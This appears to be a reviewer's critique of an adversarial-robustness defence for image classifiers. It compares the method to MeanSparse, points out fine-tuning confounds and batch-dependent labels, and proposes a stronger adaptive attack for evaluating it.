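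MeanSparse is a close precedent for Wang's method. Both are added to already trained networks and have a poor gradient. MeanSparse's gains of one to two points turned into losses under a better attack. Wang's gains are about as large, except for a gain of 5.6 points on one CIFAR-10 network.

The comparison also doesn't control for fine-tuning, since the new classifier received extra adversarial training and the original linear layers did not. The inner-product version is a poor substitute for a fine-tuned original layer because it also went through the mixing and had low clean accuracy. The feature extractor is frozen, so the attacker can reach the same features as before, and any real gain must come from better-placed boundaries. A few more epochs of adversarial training might also improve a linear layer's boundaries.

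The dependence on the batch is a problem for the threat model. The same photograph can get different labels depending on which other images accompany it, so an attack that fails in one batch may succeed in another. If a batch contains several images of one class, their average may help classify each of them, so even the order of the test images can affect accuracy. An attacker who submits several images in one batch could use some of them to shift the centroids and change the label of another. Ordinary robust accuracy does not cover any of these cases because it is meant for networks that classify each image on its own.

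A stronger test would keep the other images in the batch clean and fixed, then try each wrong class $j$ in turn. The attack would push the provisional label toward $j$ and reduce $\lVert z - H_j \rVert - \lVert z - H_y \rVert$. It would compute the batch centroids as if the provisional label were already $j$, which avoids the jump in the centroids when that label changes. The tester would then repeat the attack on each image with different images in the rest of the batch, and give the original linear layer the same fine-tuning before comparing the two.
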